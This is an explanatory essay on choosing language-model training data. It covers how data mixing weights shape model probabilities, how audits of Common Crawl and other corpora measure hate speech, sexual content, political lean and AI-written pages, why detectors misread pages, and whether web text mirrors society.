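# Whose discourse should language models be trained on? Describing web text and choosing training data

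## What is the dispute, and why does the choice of text matter to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Most of that text comes from the public web, which includes encyclopedias and scientific papers but also pornography, racist abuse and stereotypes. Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn from language more or less as people use it, or from text chosen for the attitudes it expresses.

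Luccioni and Viviano (2021) summarize the disagreement in *What's in the Box?*, which measured how much hate speech and sexual material appears in a sample of Common Crawl, the best-known public copy of the web. They called their approach "purely descriptive" and granted that one could argue that the collection, with its sexual content, hate speech and biases, is "an accurate portrayal of the discourse of modern society". But they wrote that it was "up for debate" whether the research community wants that discourse to train the models that translate texts, shape search results and answer questions.

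### The terms of the debate

A corpus is a collection of text that people use to study language or to train a language model. Linguists usually decide what kind of language they want to study and then gather a corpus to represent it. Developers of language models more often take what text they can get. Still, any corpus represents some variety of language, meaning the language of particular people on particular occasions in a particular period. Trott explains this in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, drawing on work by the linguist Jack Grieve and colleagues.

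A web crawl is an automatic copy of many web pages. The non-profit organisation Common Crawl regularly publishes one, and its archive is also called Common Crawl. The organisation counts 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl. Some companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic (2026) lists text from its crawlers among the sources in its public summary of the training data for its model Claude Opus 5, so the dispute still applies to models newer than those of 2021.

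Training then happens in stages, as described in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Pretraining, which comes first and takes by far the longest, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in the corpus. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a passage but has had no special training in how to behave toward a user. Post-training teaches that behavior. Developers show the model instructions with suitable responses, and then pairs of responses in which someone, usually a human rater, has marked one as better.

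Curation means any choice about what goes into a corpus, whatever the reason. It includes removing duplicate pages, adding a library of books, and running a quality filter (a rule or classifier that keeps pages judged well written or useful). Selection by values is the narrower practice of keeping, dropping or adding text because of the attitudes or conduct it expresses. Curation need not remove anything. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, distinguish data selection, which keeps or drops individual documents, from data mixing, which sets how often training draws on each source. Mixing gets less attention in public argument than filtering, though its effect on a model is easier to calculate.

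### How the mix of text becomes a prediction

At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce this penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already in it. Jurafsky and Martin give "The professor said that he" as an example of what a model can pick up in this way. A model that sees many such sentences may come to link professors with male pronouns only.

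This procedure trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in its corpus instead of always picking the most common word. Suppose that in some corpus "the nurse said" comes before "she" 84 percent of the time and before "he" the other 16 percent. A model that gives each pronoun 50 percent has an average loss of 0.693 (in natural logarithms). If it gives "she" 75 percent, the loss falls to 0.463, and at 84 percent, the frequency in the corpus, it reaches its minimum of 0.440. Above 84 percent the loss rises again. At 99 percent it is 0.745, higher than at 50 percent, because each "he" now adds so much to the loss.

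*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form of this result. Write p for the distribution of the text and q for the model's. Then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p), the entropy, depends on the text alone, and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from those of the text. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Training can do nothing about the entropy, so all it can do is move q toward p.

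This is an ideal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a base model would need a prohibitively large amount of data to match its training distribution exactly, and that actual models have to generalise from passages they have seen to passages they have not. Still, pretraining pushes a model toward matching whatever the corpus contains.

Now the corpus is nearly always a blend. Developers divide it into sources and give each source i a weight wᵢ, the probability that the next training passage comes from there. The weights are zero or more and add up to one. If pᵢ is the distribution of text within source i, the model trains on

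p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

which, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes, is itself a valid probability distribution. It is therefore a perfectly good target for the training procedure, whatever the weights are.

A made-up case with two sources shows what the weights do. In source A, "she" follows "the nurse said" 90 percent of the time, and in source B 60 percent. Suppose the phrase is equally common in both. With weights of 80 and 20 percent the blend gives

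0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

and with equal weights it gives

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75.

The best predictor of the blend would therefore assign "she" a probability of 84 percent in one case and 75 percent in the other. Someone can make this difference by changing two numbers in a settings file, without rewriting a sentence or banning a page.

This result depends on the assumption that the phrase is equally common in both sources. The formula holds for whole passages, but for the word after a particular phrase, each source counts in proportion to its weight multiplied by how often the phrase occurs in it. If source B mentions nurses speaking four times as often as source A, the 80/20 mix contains equal numbers of such sentences from each, and the answer is 75 percent again. So setting weights by source does not set them by topic, and a small source can dominate a subject that it covers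 heavily.

The weights used in practice can be lopsided. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens, 76.1 percent of which are from Common Crawl pages. The developers had 8.14 trillion tokens of these pages and used 4.51 trillion. They had 21.4 billion tokens of scientific papers from the arXiv repository, but the mix contains 50.8 billion, so the model trained on each paper more than twice on average. The papers still make up only 0.86 percent of the mix.

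The weights given to each source can also change during pretraining. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out a plan for another recent model in which web text makes up 69.91 percent of the first stage of pretraining, 25.81 percent of the next and 10.49 percent of the last. Because the first stage is much longer than the others, web text still accounts for roughly 60 percent of the entire run. The later stages also include examples in the instruction-and-response format of post-training, so the boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp.

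According to Chen and colleagues, developers commonly default to weighting each source by its size. More elaborate methods search for the weights that give the lowest loss on held-out text, which the model does not train on. These methods calculate the weights, but somebody still has to choose the held-out text.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined a real counterpart to the nurse example. It counted how often the names of 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as male and female words in Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. Only 28 appeared more often with female words. When OLMo 7B, a base model trained on Dolma, wrote about people in those occupations, its output largely followed the skew of the corpus and slightly exaggerated it. This is not an exact test of the formula, because counting words that share a sentence is a cruder measure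 than the frequency of the next word. But it suggests that training does push a working model toward corpus frequencies, though the model doesn't reproduce them exactly.

Turning a model's probabilities into words can exaggerate an imbalance in the corpus without any further learning. Jurafsky and Martin describe a setting for this step, the temperature, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, and counting only the two pronouns, the 84 percent in the example becomes 96.5 percent and the 75 percent becomes 90 percent. If the program always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" every time under either mix.

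Post-training goes further and changes the probabilities themselves. If developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers, the argument from cross-entropy gives no reason to expect that the probabilities will still match any corpus. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes this point about a model's confidence in its answers, and it seems to apply to pronouns too.

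### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument about training text goes astray because one word, "representative" or "biased" or "accurate", has to serve for several different questions.

*What does the corpus contain?* This question is about a set of files. In the example the answer is 84 percent, which anyone with access to the files and a sound way of counting can check.

*What does society say?* This too is a question of fact, but the files alone are not enough to answer it. One has to specify whose language is meant, and whether it includes everyday conversation as well as published pages. What society says also differs from how the world is. Labour statistics record how many nurses are women, not how often people call a nurse "she". Studies of models often use such statistics for comparison, and it is easy to start treating them as the right answer. In *Analyzing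 Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compare a model's fictional workers with United States employment figures, but state that the figures are a reference point and not a target for models to match.

*What should a model learn?* The answer depends on value judgements as well as facts. It covers all the patterns a model should have when training ends, including some that it should perhaps never display unprompted. For example, a model can't recognise a slur in someone's message unless it has learned the slur.

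What a model should say in its output depends on the application, as Luccioni and Viviano themselves acknowledge. Turkish, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she". When a model translates a Turkish passage about a particular nurse whose sex is not revealed, the 84 percent figure is a poor reason for writing "she". But a novelist who wants dialogue in the style of a given decade may want the model to follow the frequency in that decade's texts.

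Descriptive accuracy is how well a model reflects the way a stated group of people uses language. Normative correctness is how closely its output matches a stated view of what that output ought to be. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) draws the same distinction among tests of models. Some tests compare output with surveys of what people actually value, while most check it against a standard that the developers have set. The two qualities can diverge in practice. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that base models predicted people's choices in repeated bargaining and similar games better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons, though the post-trained versions did better on one-shot games.

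The 2021 remark touches on all four questions in one sentence. The measurements behind it concern what the corpus contains, and the phrase about an accurate portrayal concerns what society says. The doubt about training on that discourse concerns what a model should learn. The reason for the doubt is that these models translate and answer questions for people, which concerns what a model should say. A reader can accept the measurements, reject the claim that the portrayal is accurate, and still be undecided about whether to train on the text.

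There are two broad answers to what a model should learn. One is that pretraining text should reflect language as people use it, and developers should deal with unwanted conduct in post-training or in the finished product. The other is that developers should consider the values that text carries when choosing what to pretrain on.

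## What have audits of web text measured, and how reliable are they?

Both answers require knowing what is in the text, which audits try to establish by measuring what a corpus contains or whose writing it holds. The 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano is worth following step by step because later papers still repeat its figures and much larger studies run into the same difficulties.

### How one audit worked

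The Common Crawl release of November and December 2020 held 2.6 billion pages, more than the two researchers' hardware could handle. They drew 1 percent of its files at random and filtered the pages by language, which left 5,835,339 pages, or about 115 gigabytes of text. This sample is large enough to keep sampling error small. If they had drawn single pages, the error on a result near 5 percent would be about 0.02 percentage points either way, and drawing whole files probably adds little. Nearly all the uncertainty in the figures comes from the detectors.

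They looked for hate speech in three ways. The first was HateSonar, a fairly simple classifier that uses short sequences of words and parts of speech and was trained on posts from web forums and Twitter. The second was DELIMIT, which builds on BERT, an early neural language model, and was trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit. The third was a list of terms from Hatebase, a catalogue of hateful expressions. Because such lists produce many false positives, the researchers counted a page only if it contained three or more of the terms.

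DELIMIT flagged 5.24 percent of the pages, HateSonar 4.02 percent and the word list 6.38 percent. The researchers found no suitable classifier for sexual content, so they relied on a list of words from adult websites. At least one of these words appeared on 2.36 percent of pages.

The share of pages flagged depends heavily on the cut-off. The hate list would have flagged 17.78 percent of pages with a threshold of one term and 1.16 percent with a threshold of ten. The 6.38 percent figure for hate uses a threshold of three terms, while the 2.36 percent figure for sexual content uses a threshold of one. With a threshold of three, the sexual content figure falls to 1.36 percent. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, plots the whole distribution of toxicity scores for web text in nine languages, which is more informative than a percentage at a single cut-off.

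The three hate-speech detectors often flagged different pages, so their similar rates confirm one another less than they appear to. The word list agreed more with HateSonar than with DELIMIT, as expected, since the list and HateSonar both count words. When Luccioni and Viviano read a sample of the flagged pages, they found that the list had picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar had also caught debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method found clear cases of hate speech that the others had missed. Based on the three rates alone, the share of pages flagged by at least one method could be anywhere from 6.38 percent, if the largest set contains the other two, to 15.64 percent, if no page appears in more than one set.

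### Filtering by perplexity

The same audit tested a common quality filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the average loss, so a model that gives every next token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Developers train a small model on text they consider good, often Wikipedia, and compute its perplexity on each web page. A low score means that the page resembles that text, but the filter doesn't check specifically for hateful or sexual content.

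Luccioni and Viviano scored every page in their sample this way and sorted the pages into three equal groups. These are the percentages of pages flagged in the whole sample and in the two outer groups:

| Detector | All pages | Lowest perplexity ("high quality") | Highest perplexity ("low quality") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list, 1 or more terms | 2.36 | 1.81 | 3.97 |
| Sexual word list, 3 or more | 1.36 | 0.42 | 3.11 |
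| Sexual word list, 10 or more | 0.73 | 0.08 | 1.98 |
| Hate word list, 3 or more | 6.38 | 6.19 | 8.26 |
| HateSonar | 4.02 | 3.47 | 5.09 |
| DELIMIT | 5.24 | 5.77 | 5.66 |

Keeping only the first group would cut the rate of pages with ten or more sexual terms by 89 percent. The rate of hate speech would change much less. It would fall by 3 percent when measured with the word list and by 14 percent with HateSonar, but rise by 10 percent with DELIMIT. This is probably because many pornographic pages consist of strings of keywords, which a model of Wikipedia predicts poorly, whereas a racist essay can be written in fluent, grammatical prose.

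Because the groups are equal in size, one can also calculate the middle group's figure. For DELIMIT it is about 4.3 percent, lower than in the groups at either end. By that detector's measure, hate speech does not decline steadily as pages become more like an encyclopedia.

### What a flagged percentage means

DELIMIT flagged 5.24 percent of pages as hateful. The share that is actually hateful could be quite different, because the flagged share includes any false positives and excludes any hateful pages that DELIMIT missed.

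Suppose a corpus has 100,000 pages, 2 percent of them hateful. A detector catches 80 percent of the hateful pages and wrongly flags 4 percent of the others. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 hateful pages, but it also flags 3,920 harmless ones because there are 98,000 of them. Those 5,520 flagged pages are about 5.5 percent of the corpus, and only 29 percent of them are hateful.

In general, if h is the true share of hateful pages, c the share of them that the detector catches and e the share of other pages that it flags by mistake, then

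flagged share = h × c + (1 − h) × e.

Anyone who knows c and e can turn this round and recover the true share:

h = (flagged share − e) / (c − e).

The answer depends heavily on e, the false-alarm rate. With the same reading of 5.52 percent and the same 80 percent catch rate, the true share is 3.3 percent if the detector wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless pages, and 0.7 percent if it wrongly flags 5 percent. At the original 4 percent, a corpus with no hateful pages would still give a reading of 4 percent, which is about what HateSonar returned. To estimate something rare, an auditor has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, and on the kind of text under study. Luccioni and Viviano themselves write that such detectors need improvement before they can reliably generalise to Common Crawl.

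A recent case shows how large the effect can be. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a large part of Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. It gave 4.7 percent of documents a score of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5, which the researchers treated as harmful, and 1.0 percent the top score, "severe". They then had a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the larger model confirmed the rating for 2.7 percent and rated 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

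If the larger model's scores are correct, severe documents make up about 3 in 10,000 of the corpus instead of 1 in 100, not counting any severe documents that the classifier scored lower. The larger model also lowered the score of 85 percent of the documents at level 3. Since anything below 3 counts as acceptable, that correction alone would roughly halve the 4.7 percent. No person rescored the samples, and the researchers rechecked only flagged documents, so they can't say how many harmful ones the classifier missed. These problems mattered little for the researchers' purpose, which was to attach short moral comments to harmful text during training, because a needless comment on a harmless page does little harm. But they make 4.7 percent nearly useless as an estimate of how much of the corpus is harmful.

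Some questions also call for counting tokens rather than pages, because a model trains on tokens and a long document counts for more than a short one. The harmful documents that Minder and colleagues identified made up 4.7 percent of distinct documents but 5.5 percent of the tokens in their training mix.

### Why detectors misread pages

Hate speech detectors usually perform better in published tests than in real use. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, in twelve samples, eight by language and four from English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful. *HateDay* then scored detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above all others. Detectors averaged 87.2 percent on artificial test sentences and 40 percent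 on the datasets academics normally use, but only 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

Part of the gap comes from the arithmetic above, since academic datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate than ordinary traffic does. Another part comes from posts that are offensive but not hateful, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and share much of their vocabulary. These were tweets, so the results do not transfer directly to web pages. They are still discouraging, because developers train these detectors on sources like Twitter.

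The length of web pages is a further problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) ran the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, on web pages by cutting each page into 500-character pieces and keeping the highest score. This gives a long page many chances to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless piece had a 1 percent chance of being flagged, independently of the rest, a page of 20 harmless pieces would have an 18 percent chance.

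Detectors can also mistake reports of hate speech for hate speech. In *HateDay*, several of the harmless tweets that detectors rated most hateful reported someone else's hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". News stories and history lessons often report hate speech too. Word lists have a related problem, because they can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same slur reclaimed by members of a group and used among themselves. Searches for false claims can also return pages that reject them. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) searched a set of educational web pages for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included pages that promote the claim, a parenting site that rejects it, and a blog that poses it as a question and answers "No."

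Even people who read every post carefully get different totals if they define hate differently. *HateDay* counted attacks on people for their politics as hate, and these made up as much as 66 percent of the hateful tweets in the German sample. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) applied Twitter's own policy and put hate at 0.29 percent of tweets, averaged over languages, less than half the *HateDay* figure. The most common targets in that study were race, ethnicity and national origin, followed by gender. How each study treated political attacks may well explain much of the difference, though the samples may differ in other ways.

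### What newer audits have found

Audits have grown much larger since 2021, mostly because search tools have improved. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) trace this growth in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues made C4 fully searchable. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl with 156 billion tokens. *What's In My Big Data?*, by Elazar and colleagues, later extended the approach to several corpora, the largest with 1.4 trillion tokens. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in Apertus's training data.

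Searching that much text removes the sampling problem, but the matches can still be hard to interpret. When the researchers looked up two lists of offensive words, the most frequent English matches from one list were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", which occurred about 252 million times in total. The top French matches included *con* and *bitte*, which are vulgar in French, but *con* also means "with" in Spanish and Italian, and *bitte* means "please" in German, so stray text in those languages may have inflated the count. Many other frequent terms were ordinary words such as "dying". A developer who deleted every page with a listed word would lose a lot of medical, legal and news text. Word search works better for rare terms with a single meaning. The researchers found many mentions of two obscure chemical-weapon ingredients in languages other than English, which a developer who checks only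 English text would miss.

Mendu and colleagues, at Microsoft, tried to take account of purpose as well as vocabulary. They gave a large language model, GPT-4 Omni, detailed instructions for sorting pages into safe, "topical" and "toxic". A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report on a riot does, while a toxic page promotes the harm. They applied this to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl. The figures are percentages of pages:

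| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The Common Crawl figure for sexual material, 2.2 percent, is close to the 2.36 percent reported in 2021, although the older figure depends on a one-word threshold. The audits differ far more on hate. The 2021 detectors flagged 20 to 30 times as large a share of pages as the 0.2 percent in the newer audit, and adding topical pages raises the newer total to only 1.4 percent. Changes in the crawl may explain some of this gap, but the tools and definitions differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. Estimates of pornography are steadier because it is fairly easy to recognise.

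The table also shows that filtering changes the mix of subjects. C4 and FineWeb contain less pornography than the raw crawl and more neutral discussion of hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues connect this with the larger share of news, health and law in the filtered corpora. Raw Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to discard. But FineWeb's toxic total is almost as high as the raw crawl's, partly because of pages on self-harm, which the researchers define to include extreme dieting.

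They did measure their tool's errors, using 491 web pages labelled by two in-house experts. The tool found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. For hate and violence it found only 61 percent, and 73 percent of its flags were correct, mainly because of pages that report hateful incidents. Here, too, the test scores do not carry over to the corpus. The test set contained many harmful and borderline pages by design, and 43 of them, nearly 9 percent of the set, were toxic for hate or violence. The scores imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the remaining pages. In the corpora it flagged at most 0.3 percent of all pages for hate, so its false-alarm rate there must be much lower. The share of those flagged pages that are really hateful is unknown.

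Other projects label whole corpora by subject. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts Common Crawl pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Its designers repeatedly asked a language model to classify pages, reviewed the answers, and revised the categories to suit what the model could do. They put mathematics under science and technology, and farming under industry. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels every document in a corpus of 24 trillion tokens by topic, format, complexity and quality. It uses a small model whose score for annotator agreement is within 3 percent of a much larger model's. Such labels make it easy to estimate how much of a corpus concerns medicine, for example, but the estimate depends on how each project defined its categories.

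Political leaning is harder to label. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four open pretraining corpora, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, with one as tie-breaker, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents made up 3.1 to 4.5 percent of each corpus and right-leaning ones 1.4 to 2.2 percent, so there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The neutral label covered both apolitical and centrist text.

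The direction of this result seems fairly secure. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning pieces and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so its misses would tend to understate the imbalance. A separate count for three of the corpora, based only on the known leanings of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction. The exact percentages are less secure because about 95 percent of the documents are neutral. If the classifier mislabelled even 1 percent of those as left-leaning, they would make up roughly a quarter of the left-leaning total. The researchers also compared stances on eight policy issues in the training text with those of models trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. They stress that this does not show that changing the text would change the models.

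Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified state media pages by their web addresses instead of classifying the text. They collected 1,183 addresses of state media outlets, from the BBC to Russia's RT, and searched for pages from those addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. Such pages made up only 0.36 percent of the English crawl in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. They are much more common in some smaller languages, making up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. An average over the whole corpus would hide these differences.

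A page's web address is good evidence of who published it, so this method is much less error-prone than a hate detector, though the address doesn't show whether the page contains propaganda or a football score. Li and colleagues also had to use judgement to divide outlets into independent and government-controlled. By their count, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. But they applied 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the raters moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the steep climb since late 2024 to publishers, most of them independent, opting out of web crawling, not to a large number of new controlled pages.

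### Corpora that outsiders cannot audit

All of these studies used Common Crawl or other published corpora, but most developers don't publish their training text. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that even companies that publicly release a model's weights typically describe its data sources only in broad terms. A public summary such as Anthropic's lists kinds of sources but doesn't include the text a detector would need to analyze.

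Audits of open corpora are a poor guide to what closed corpora contain. A company may start from the same Common Crawl pages, but filtering can change the mix considerably. Mendu and colleagues found that the share of sexual pages in C4 is less than a quarter of that in the raw crawl. Repetition also matters. Dolma 3 repeats highly rated documents between two and seven times, so even a perfect count of distinct pages would not give the mix a model is trained on. For a closed corpus, outsiders know neither the filters nor the number of repeats, and they can't check a company's statement that it removed some kind of content. Post-training data is even harder to obtain. Ceron and colleagues studied three model families but could examine this data for only one, Olmo 3.

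Researchers have induced GPT-2 and ChatGPT to reproduce passages of their training text, including people's names and contact details. A recovered passage proves that the text was in the corpus, but doesn't show how common such text was.

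## Does web text mirror society?

Even a perfect audit would only show what a corpus contains. Whether the text portrays society also depends on who wrote it and in what circumstances. Luccioni and Viviano raised this doubt right after granting that one could call Common Crawl an accurate portrayal. They wrote that the crawl over-represents young English speakers in developed countries, and that people tend to behave worse online, where they are anonymous and get no immediate reaction. So the writers may be unrepresentative, and people may write things online that they would never say elsewhere.

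*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the race to build ever larger language models, argues that a web corpus's size does not guarantee that it covers the ways in which different people see the world. A person's words reach the corpus only after several steps of selection. The person needs internet access, has to write on a public site, and has to put up with any harassment there. A crawler then has to find the page, and developers have to keep it when they filter the crawl. Bender and colleagues argue that people with dominant views are more likely to get through each step.

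Some of the numbers behind this argument are now ten years old. Newer ones weaken it in places and strengthen it in others.

### Who is online, and who writes

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, now use the internet. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, and 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in rural areas. Lack of access therefore explains a great deal about whose writing is missing from the web in poor countries, but little in rich ones.

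Writing on the web is far more uneven than access to it. The ITU estimates that 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women are online, so women make up roughly 48 percent of internet users if there are about as many women as men. Yet surveys cited by Bender and colleagues found that between 8.8 and 15 percent of the people who write Wikipedia are women or girls. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. These surveys may be out of date, but a five-point gap in access could hardly produce gender differences that large.

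Bender and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how sites treat their users. They cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and let the senders keep their accounts. The cases come from ethnographic research, which can show that this happens but not how often.

Even among people who post, a few write most of the text. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 percent of all tweets by American adults.

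Language is easier to measure than sex or age, because a program can usually identify it from the page. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. English accounts for 42.1 percent of pages and 18.5 percent of speakers, Chinese for 5.6 and 14.3 percent, and Arabic for 0.7 and 4.1 percent. Per speaker, English has about six times as many pages as Chinese and 13 times as many as Arabic.

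It is less clear how much of this imbalance comes from the web and how much from the crawler. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates the languages of the whole web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites instead of pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use Common Crawl's own language labels, but separate pages that are only in English from pages that mix English with another language. The results differ widely:

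| Measure | English, percent |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages with any English (Visokay and colleagues) | 60.9 |
| Websites (W3Techs) | 49.5 |
| Common Crawl pages (Wilson and colleagues) | 42.1 |
| Common Crawl pages in English only (Visokay and colleagues) | 35.9 |
| Pages on the whole web (OBDILCI) | 20.1 |
| Speakers (Wilson and colleagues) | 18.5 |

If the estimate for the whole web is roughly right, English has hardly more pages than expected from its number of speakers, and most of its excess in Common Crawl comes from the way the crawler finds pages. The same estimate puts Chinese at 19 percent of the web, more than three times its share of the crawl. But nobody has a list of all the pages on the web, so any such estimate is indirect and uncertain.

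Common Crawl does not think the balance is right either. To address the over-representation of English, it started a project in December 2024 in which speakers of other languages suggest sites to crawl. Writing for the organisation in *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says that the dataset should represent "the open web", which is a more modest aim than representing society.

### What the crawler reaches

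Much of what people write is not on the open web. Crawlers can't reach private messages or closed groups, and Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which draws on Common Crawl, notes that sites with paywalls or logins are probably under-represented too. Crawlers can also miss public pages if few other pages link to them. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people in the United States and Britain who blog about age discrimination. Some of them prefer blogs to the big social media sites for sensitive subjects, and a crawler is less likely to find a small circle of blogs with few links.

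Common Crawl says it tries not to overload servers and follows robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers should leave alone. As a result, highly ranked domains tend to be under-represented relative to their importance.

More site owners now use that file to refuse AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) estimated that in a single year these refusals came to cover at least 5 percent of the text in C4, the filtered version of Common Crawl, and at least 28 percent of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Those sources include many news sites, so the loss is not random.

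Li and colleagues' figures on state media show how quickly the makeup of a crawl can change. Between the crawls of January and June 2025, the share of English state media pages that came from independent outlets fell from 13.1 to 5.7 percent. The counts alone can't show whether those outlets published less or the crawler collected less of what they published, so the drop doesn't establish that independent public broadcasters lost more than half their share of the conversation in those five months.

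### Pages that language models write

A growing share of web text is written by chatbots or with their help. Visokay and colleagues ran detectors for such text on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026. To measure false alarms, they used crawls from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web and nearly every flag was therefore a mistake. Auditors of hate speech have no comparable period. After correcting for errors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 percent on .com addresses but about 6 percent on .edu and .gov.

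Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), who carried out the Pew study, used one of the same detectors and found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages, as Pew's results for 2021 suggest, and catches 72.5 percent of machine-written ones, the rate that Visokay and colleagues calculated for fully machine-written English. Then 10 percent flagged means that

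(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01) = 12.6 percent

of pages are machine-written. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cut-off. With the one that Visokay and colleagues used, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, several times Pew's rate. They also left out pages with less than 500 characters of text. Both studies show a steep rise, but the present level is still uncertain.

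The rise is steeper among new pages. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, though, and Pew warns that they are not a random selection.

Whether a sample of web text meant to represent society should include pages written by chatbots depends on what the sample is for. If the owner of a pizza restaurant asks a chatbot to describe the menu and publishes the result, customers read it like any other page. But the phrasing comes from a model trained on earlier web pages, so a crawl that includes it partly reflects earlier crawls. A researcher studying what people read would keep the page, while one studying how restaurant owners write would probably drop it.

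### Can a corpus be too large to be a sample?

Collecting more text does not correct these imbalances, because a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. Suppose half of a population holds some opinion, but those who hold it are three times as likely to write about the subject. Then 75 percent of the writers will hold it. With 100 randomly chosen writers, the result will usually fall between about 66 and 84 percent. With a million, it will almost always be within a tenth of a percentage point of 75. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it is still about 25 points above the true figure of 50 percent. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

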